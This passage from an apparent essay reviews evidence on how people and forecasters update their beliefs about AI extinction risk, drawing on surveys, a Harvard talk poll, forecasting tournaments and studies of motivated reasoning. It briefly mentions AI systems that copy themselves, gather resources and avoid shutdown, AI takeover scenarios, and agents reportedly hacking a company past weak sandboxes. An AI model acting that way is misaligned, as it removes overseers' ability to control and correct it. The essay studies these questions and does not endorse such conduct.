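Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that want the public to demand stronger AI policy, and they wrote the messages themselves. They had already argued in earlier research for a focus on jobs and relationships, so the result suited them. But they believe the extinction risk is real and are telling their own side to stop leading with it, while bias usually pushes campaigners the other way.

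The bigger problem is that the test measured which messages people preferred. Nobody gave an opinion about AI both before and after reading, so the test could not have detected any of the three patterns. Because people had to choose between messages, one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. A parent may well pick a message about children over one about extinction and still become more worried about both.

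Experiments that measured beliefs provide evidence against the avoidance theory. The frightening article in Johanna's experiment raised perceived risk more than the gentler ones, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised it too. Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right about action, since people can believe in a danger without signing a petition about it. In Johanna's experiment, however, fear was also associated with more support for pausing AI development.

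### The experiment nobody has run

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read a full extinction argument, a full rebuttal, both or neither, and then compared the effects on people with high and low initial estimates of the risk. The newest two-sided tests lack random assignment. Kestin and Soares surveyed one audience at one event, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that heard a pro-safety script and a techno-optimist one.

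One obstacle is the number of participants these experiments need. Suppose that people's second answers typically differ by 15 points from what their first answers would predict. A researcher would then need about 220 people who hear the debate and 220 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point shift in the average. Detecting, with the same probability, that the debate moves worried listeners four points more than skeptical ones takes about 1,760 people, four times as many, because each group is split in half and the noise in all four halves adds up. Adding groups that hear only the extinction argument or only the rebuttal doubles the total again, to roughly 3,500.

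Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 people in four groups, so a study on this scale is affordable. Researchers would need to ask participants for their P(doom) before the experiment, preferably several days before. When AI Impacts asked twice within a few minutes, 65% of people in the largest poll gave the same answer both times, and some of them may have done so only to look consistent.

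## Newcomers, experts and forecasters who heard the other side

There is no randomized experiment on full debates about AI extinction, so the best evidence comes from people who gave estimates before and after long exchanges. An audience at Harvard listened for about an hour, and a group of forecasters argued for eight weeks. Neither study had a control group, so neither can isolate the effect of the arguments, but both exposed people to much more argument than a few headlines would. The forecasting study comes close to the hardest test of the view that hearing both sides hardens opinions, in which well-informed opponents spend weeks answering each other.

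### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had gathered from academics and people in AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, which may help them interpret human goals. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

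Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

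The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. If raising and lowering had been equally likely, a split this lopsided would happen about once in 10,000 times. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the rise, because its effects should roughly cancel in an audience whose average starts in the middle.

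People in the second survey also reported how much they had heard about the topic before that day. The one person who had heard nothing is not in the table.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
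| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

People's first estimates did not significantly predict how their estimates changed, and d in the equation for testing polarization would be close to zero. However, although people arrived with similar estimates regardless of how familiar they were with the topic, those who had heard more about it tended to give lower estimates after the event. If every group had started at 50%, the people with little familiarity would have left at 62% and the self-described experts at 46%.

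This resembles the nanotechnology experiments, except that people divided by familiarity instead of values. The correlation afterward was weak (−0.25), and the result for experts depends on ten people, only two of whom changed their answers. The pattern is more solid among the other 78 people in the table, where the share who moved up falls steadily as familiarity rises.

People rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, though, and the talk may have affected their answers. Someone who had just heard surprising arguments might decide that they had known only "a little" before, while someone who found nothing new might rate their earlier knowledge higher. Part of the pattern would then appear even if earlier knowledge made no difference to how far people were moved. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this.

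### What the Harvard result can support

Soares, the speaker, and Kestin, the moderator, were the study's two authors. They disclose its weaknesses in their paper, and anonymous polling left them little room to influence individual answers. But the event was their own, and they had an obvious interest in finding that it worked.

The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question about the likelihood of extinction, without assuming unimpeded development, their median answer was 5%. The event therefore shows little about how committed skeptics respond, because few of them can have attended.

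Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If those who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high. Some who stayed may have given higher numbers because they sensed what the organizers hoped to see. The wide answer ranges also add noise, since someone whose estimate changes from 59% to 61% is counted as moving 20 points.

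The event was closer to a single speaker's two-sided message than to a debate. Kestin raised objections, but nobody was assigned to defend them, and Soares could reply to each one. The average might have been different if a skeptic had been given 13 minutes of her own.

Given those limits, the result fits parallel updating better than hardening. The audience moved modestly toward the side that had the better platform, and people who started low were about as likely to move as people who started high. The average rise of six points is close to Coppock's estimate of five for a typical persuasive message. If it fades as quickly as the effects he measured, two or three points would remain after ten days, but Kestin and Soares did not follow up with participants.

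The audience's increased confidence does look a little like hardening. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among people with little familiarity with the subject, unsurprisingly, since they had just learned something. But it also rose among people whose estimates had not changed. Some of the Harvard audience may have grown surer of what they already thought, like the people Thouless studied in 1935. An opinion can become firmer without becoming more extreme, and it will then probably be harder to change at the next debate.

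The people who already knew the topic mostly kept their estimates, which could reflect either resistance or good sense. A summary contains little new evidence for someone who has read the book and the replies to it, so their estimate should hardly change. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. That might explain why two of them lowered their estimates, but two people are too few to need an explanation.

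### Four months of a tournament

Forecasters have spent much longer on the question. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other sources. They included domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events less than two years away. The institute paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others. At the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

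Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal Bayesians would, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views. Doing that is easier when nobody can check a forecast for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Both observations fit the idea that people looked for confirming evidence. But the forecasts would follow the same pattern if these participants sincerely thought that AI will be safe until it becomes far more capable than people.

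The tournament may also have been a poor place to change anyone's mind. In comments on the announcement, one participant said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten their own reasoning by the time it came. Another said their views had never been changed by a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and a third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants seem to have resisted persuasion, but there is no sign that the exchange drove them apart.

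### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the superforecasters would have worried more if they had properly understood the case for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. They published a version in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

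The organizers recruited 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organizers expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. The organizers looked for collaborative people in both camps, so they probably left out those most likely to resist changing their minds.

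The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried camp. Before it began, the organizers asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most later attended sessions with outside experts on the subject. Both camps argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarize the other's views. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative.

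The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. This is narrower than P(doom), because the answer would be no if AI took control of the world but left most people alive and the economy running.

| | Skeptics | Worried participants | Gap |
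|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% → 0.12% | 25% → 20% | 24.9 → 19.9 points |
| Mean | 0.54% → 0.46% | 28.4% → 23.8% | 27.9 → 23.3 points |

The two camps' medians moved toward each other. The gap between them shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3, and most of the log-odds change came from the worried camp.

Unlike the medians, the means fell in both camps, by about 15% each, which looks more like parallel updating than convergence. With 11 people in each camp, one or two high estimates can strongly shift a mean, so this is only a reason to be careful with the medians, and neither measure shows the camps moving apart.

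Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them, and a tenth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. That spring, GPT-4 had just come out and governments were beginning to respond. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they had become more hopeful about regulation or public attention. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because the leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger.

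Of the others, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and one gave no reason. The sixth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive. So only one or two may have moved because of the exchange. Graham and Coppock found that people are poor judges of what changed their opinions, so the discussions may have influenced participants more than they realized. But there was no control group that followed the news and skipped the arguments, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

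This result counts against the view that hearing the other side hardens opinions. The participants did not polarize, even though they knew the subject, held strong opinions, and spent weeks criticizing unwelcome arguments, which are the conditions under which Taber and Lodge would expect polarization. The organizers removed one likely cause by keeping the discussion polite, and people who forecast for a hobby or a living may take more pride than most in changing their minds. Even so, a strong tendency to harden should have shown up within eight weeks.

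### They understood each other and still disagreed

Misunderstanding between the two camps could explain the lack of movement, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides. The worried participants wrote that skeptics think extinction requires many unlikely steps, killing every last human is very hard, and the case for worry is mostly theory. The skeptics had made the same points themselves, and they could explain why the worried participants thought that developers would struggle to control what AI systems aim for and that competition would make companies careless.

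People can repeat an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other side had misread them. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 worried participants were satisfied with the other group, while one skeptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied. Still, not knowing the other side's arguments can't explain a gap this large.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. Participants and organizers came up with about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate what each person's estimate should be if the event did not happen, because the two estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average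 to the person's current estimate.

In one example, a worried participant gives catastrophe a 25% chance. They think there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate should rise to (25 − 0.2 × 6.2) ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%.

The table shows each camp's median answers to some of the more informative questions. Each number is a separate median, so the figures in a row don't average out exactly.

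| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / skeptics | Worried camp's estimate of catastrophe: if it happens / if not | Skeptics' estimate: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI system can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected AI safety researchers change their views | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
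| Technologies capable of causing extinction advance | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The question about AI systems copying themselves was among the best at bringing the camps together. Skeptics would become ten times more worried if evaluators found this ability, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory. Worried participants would become slightly less worried if several years passed without such a finding. But most skeptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, so learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

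Several popular topics were even less useful. The median participant in either camp would not have changed their estimate after learning whether the US economy would grow unusually fast before 2030 or whether AI risk would become more politicized.

The two camps disagreed mostly about what would happen further in the future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% among the worried. They disagreed about when AI would far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

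The two camps were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median forecast was 40% in the worried camp and 30% among the skeptics. Many skeptics also considered their own low numbers alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." So two people can disagree widely about P(doom) by 2100 but much less about whether AI is dangerous enough to deserve attention.

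### Whether staying put was reasonable

Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants thought about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried camp was also more willing to rely on arguments with many steps. Jern and colleagues show that background beliefs like these can make it reasonable for two people to respond differently to the same evidence. Most of the arguments were also familiar, at least to the worried camp, and nothing that happened in two months could have shown who was right about 2100.

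The skeptics also had a mathematical reason to expect little change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of soon raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate should therefore think worrying news is unlikely, but should raise the estimate a lot if it arrives.

There is a good argument that both camps should have moved further anyway. Each had spent weeks with intelligent people who had studied the same question and reached a very different answer. Suppose a skeptic gives the worried camp's way of reasoning a 1% chance of being right, and that reasoning leads to an estimate of 20%. That alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the skeptic's estimate, which is more than the median skeptic's entire final estimate of 0.12%, so the median skeptic must have given the other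 side's approach almost no weight. A worried participant who gave the skeptics equal weight would have fallen to about 10%, but the median worried participant ended at 20%.

A skeptic could be right that long chains of reasoning about unprecedented disasters have such a bad record that they deserve almost no weight, but more than 99% confidence in that claim is a lot. Very small estimates may also be less informative than they seem. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee, replying to comments on the tournament announcement, expected this to affect forecasters less than the public. Even a tiny fraction of that effect would far exceed the difference between 0.12% and 0.2%.

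Participants said their own peers' opinions would move them most. The median worried participant's estimate would be 32% or 6%, depending on whether respected AI safety researchers changed their views, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1% either way. Superforecasters had much more influence on the skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues think people probably treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that important new evidence has appeared. They acknowledge that some may just be deferring to their own group, and leave open how much explicit argument matters compared with worldviews that are hard to put into words, or with motives unrelated to the truth.

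The two camps therefore appear to have resisted each other's arguments, though much of this was probably reasonable persistence. The hardest part to defend is how little weight each camp gave to the other's judgment. That could come from bias or from an honest belief that the other side uses unreliable methods, and the final estimates would look the same either way.

### How the nearer forecasts have fared

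Forecasters could resolve some of this by finding out who predicts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students:

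| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Since the superforecasters were the less worried group, this is some evidence against the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly.

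But the experts did worse on climate technology. They expected devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tons in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may tend to expect fast progress in everything, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate here. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

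People's accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so neither side can dismiss the other as worse at forecasting. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. These results give neither side much reason to defer to the other. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, as do most of the cruxes from 2023.

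Newer surveys by the institute suggest that events can bring experts and superforecasters closer together, though argument did not. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked a separate panel how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half.

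Both groups moved in the same direction, and the group that had expected less moved further, which is reasonable if the news surprised its members more. Still, 74% of people stayed within one point of their first forecast. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median forecast was that by 2028 an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts' was 2030.

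People can agree that AI will be powerful without agreeing that it will be deadly. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. So a superforecaster who raises an estimate of AI's impact may be thinking mostly of benefits.

The panel's views on catastrophe are harder to compare with the earlier ones. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June about an AI-related disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a disaster of that size a 12% chance, but they were different people and the institute had not asked them to assume any pace of progress. Superforecasters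 were slightly more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave it a 70% chance, and experts gave it 62%.

No one appears to have published new estimates from the 22 people who argued in 2023. The tournament forecasts are even older, since participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The skeptics said that theory had not persuaded them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Asking them again would show whether anything since 2023 has changed their minds.

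## Whether motivated reasoning explains disagreement about AI risk

The organizers of the 2023 exchange between forecasters traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how the world works. In public, though, each camp often accuses the other of believing what it wants to believe. An audience that hears both sides will probably hear these accusations too, and a listener who accepts one has a reason to discount whatever the accused person says next.

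### The charges

Critics usually accuse skeptics of protecting their income, their careers or their peace of mind. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio writes that he himself once "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He had described the experience three years earlier, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI, understood the argument, and went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He says that most people want to see themselves as good, so they find comfort in reassuring arguments.

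Others point to financial motives. A TIME article about the investor Marc Andreessen says he is selling a vision of the future "in which he is heavily invested". His fund backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by his firm a16z, Andreessen (2023) makes similar charges against people who worry about AI. He compares them to supporters of the 1920s ban on alcohol. Some were "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and others were "bootleggers", who made a fortune from the ban. He thinks the bootleggers of AI are safety researchers who are "paid to be doomers" and chief executives who want regulation to shut out competitors. He also thinks that some people who build AI call it dangerous to make their own work seem important, and that others have joined something like a cult.

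Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is just as blunt, saying that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He means effective altruism, a philosophical movement known for its concern about AI, and he accuses its followers of "paranoia". Lennard (2026), writing from the left in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

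Only some of these are charges of motivated reasoning. A bootlegger who warns about AI because it pays is insincere, but his reasoning may be excellent. An organization that hires only people worried about AI will have staff whose pay matches their beliefs, even if the pay never changed anyone's mind. Paranoia would be a different kind of error, since frightened people often believe things they would rather not believe.

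### The replies

LeCun replies that he has technical reasons for his view. He says that when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they did exactly what people had asked them to do, and the "sandboxes" meant to contain them were badly designed. Engineers can check these claims without knowing his motives. The charge about careers also doesn't fit most skeptics. In the Rethink Priorities survey that first tested the 2023 extinction statement on the public, 26% of Americans disagreed with it, and few of them could have had AI careers to protect.

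People worried about AI risk reply that their belief is unpleasant and that acting on it can mean giving up a job. Bengio writes in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic was leaving the industry because of the danger. Benton (2026) gives similar reasons for leaving Anthropic in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*.

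Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, answer the charge that extinction talk serves technology companies. They point out that many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics, politicians and others who don't share the executives' interests. They also find no evidence that such talk brought in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. LeCun, though a critic of the executives' warnings, supports this argument when he calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

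The resignations are good evidence that these people mean what they say, but weaker evidence that they aren't motivated by a wish for status or purpose, which a public resignation can satisfy. Benton was about to join METR, an organization that evaluates the safety of AI systems. Bengio, whose earlier career gave him a motive to doubt the danger, now has a motive to believe in it because he has founded LawZero, a nonprofit to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million.

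The employees who stay are harder to explain. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, describing colleagues who keep working even though they see "a decent chance" that AI will spiral out of control. If income determined belief, they should have persuaded themselves long ago that AI was safe. Andreessen would answer that they are claiming credit for something important. But he also advises judging worried people by their actions, and by that test the ones who quit look sincere. A theory about motives doesn't predict much if it can explain both staying and quitting.

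Even Bengio's confession doesn't establish that motivated reasoning explains his earlier calm. In his 2023 essay he also says he was calm because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were incompetent. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he changed his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. Someone with no personal stake could have been calm before and worried afterward for the same reasons.

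A motive, if it exists, affects how much weight a person's testimony deserves. Suppose a listener thinks a researcher would warn about AI with 90% probability if it were dangerous and 30% if it were safe. Her warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the listener decides that her salary would make her give the warning 90% of the time in either case, the ratio falls to 1 and the warning is no longer evidence of danger. Any test result she describes is still as strong as evidence as it was before, provided the listener can check it. Andreessen accepts this point, at least in principle, when he writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives".

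Accusing experts of motivated reasoning could by itself polarize an audience. If listeners who worry about AI risk and listeners who doubt it each believe the accusation only about the other side's experts, each group will trust its own experts and ignore the other's. This could happen even if both groups judged the arguments the same way.

### Field's survey of experts

Field's survey gives some evidence about what correlates with experts' concern about AI risk. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers (at most ten people), most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship program where Field did the survey.

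The table shows how they rated six of his nine statements before the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
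| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

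The statements about turning AI off and about AGI being too far away divided people most. People who agreed that AI is a tool also tended to agree that it can be turned off and that the risks are overstated. Field therefore describes two worldviews, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

He also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among those familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

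Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. But as with Bryson Gillette's quiz, people may have learned more because they were already worried. Motive would also produce this pattern, since a researcher who doesn't want to doubt her work can avoid reading about its dangers, and one who earns a living from safety has to know the vocabulary. The 90% who didn't reply may also include skeptics who know the arguments well and are tired of them, and their absence would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

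The correlation is small, as familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The few safety researchers could have produced much of it. If their familiarity was one and a half standard deviations higher than everyone else's, which is a guess, the difference between them and the other experts would create a correlation of about −0.18 even if familiarity and answers were unrelated among the rest.

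Field also found that the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A skeptic could infer from this that worry comes from not knowing how AI systems work, and anyone who accepts the first inference about ignorance should take this one seriously too.

The table gives a rough test of the idea that income makes people dismissive of AI risk. People in industry were the most likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that AI will remain a tool, as we would expect if the idea were true. But they were less likely than academics to say that AGI is too far away to worry about or that we can always turn AI off, and they disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the sample included fewer than 20 people from industry and their jobs weren't randomly assigned.

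### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examine the arguments themselves. They had language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from transcripts of 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show that often features AI researchers and executives. The models labeled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value, and added premises that the speaker seemed to assume without stating. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work against the source and made the final decision.

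On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and judged that the two arguments truly contradicted each other in 82% of them. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers resolved everything else.

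| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The few remaining disagreements concerned definitions. The guests argued mostly about what AI will do and how, and less about values than their many value claims would suggest. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to block bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require software without a single bug for a century or more, and that there would be no chance to try again after an extinction.

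The method seems able to detect disputes about values. When the researchers applied it to arguments about AI companions and human relationships, a third of the disagreements concerned values. Two human reviewers also checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But they checked only the extraction, and classifying the disagreements is harder. The models had inferred more than 40% of the value premises, so a mistake about what a guest took for granted could easily hide a conflict. The guests are also an unusual sample, since many are technical people invited to talk about technology. Most of the pairs never spoke to each other, so nobody knows which disagreements a conversation would have cleared up.

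None of this can show whether motives shaped the guests' reasoning. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people argue as they do, and they note that what people say may not match their private reasoning. An investor who wants AI to be safe won't cite his investments as a reason to think it is. He will say that progress will be gradual or that engineers will fix problems as they arise, and the models will correctly record the first as a forecast and the second as a causal claim.

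Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only if they can build a reasonable case for it. That is hard to do with facts that others can check and much easier with forecasts about 2060. People with strong motives would therefore tend to agree about current facts and disagree about causes and the future. Koçak and colleagues found this pattern, which is decent evidence against the idea that the two camps simply have different morals. But honest people facing an uncertain future would also disagree in this way, so the study isn't evidence for or against motivated reasoning.

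### The reasons people give

Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,101 Americans recruited online, and two researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Some named other priorities or denied that AI would cause extinction. 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet, 8.8% said humans would stay in control, and 8.8% mentioned AI's benefits. Only 2.9% dismissed the worry as science fiction.

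None of these themes is a motive, but people rarely know or admit that they believe something because it is comforting. Rethink Priorities warns that the comments may be rationalizations, and that some people might keep disagreeing even if someone answered their stated objection.

The statement's wording also seems to have suggested some of the reasons people gave for disagreeing. It compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was not as bad. Without that comparison, they might have disagreed just as much and given a different reason. Younger people were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%), often mentioning climate change. This could be the real cause of their disagreement, or just the first reason that came to mind for people who already thought a lot about the climate.

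The comments about benefits look most like wishful thinking, because a technology's benefits don't make it less likely to kill everyone. One person disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach" and said people should embrace AI. But the statement was about priorities, so this comment could also come from someone who expects great benefits and reasonably objects to a policy that might delay them.

Rethink Priorities did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. Its analysis therefore can't show whether worried people give better reasons than skeptics.

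An experiment could measure how far people's stated reasons cause their beliefs. Some respondents said that AI could not hurt anyone without a physical body. Researchers could give a random half of them a good answer to that objection and see whether they changed their minds about AI risk. If they accepted the answer but raised a new objection, the first one probably wasn't the cause of their view.

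### How to test for a motive

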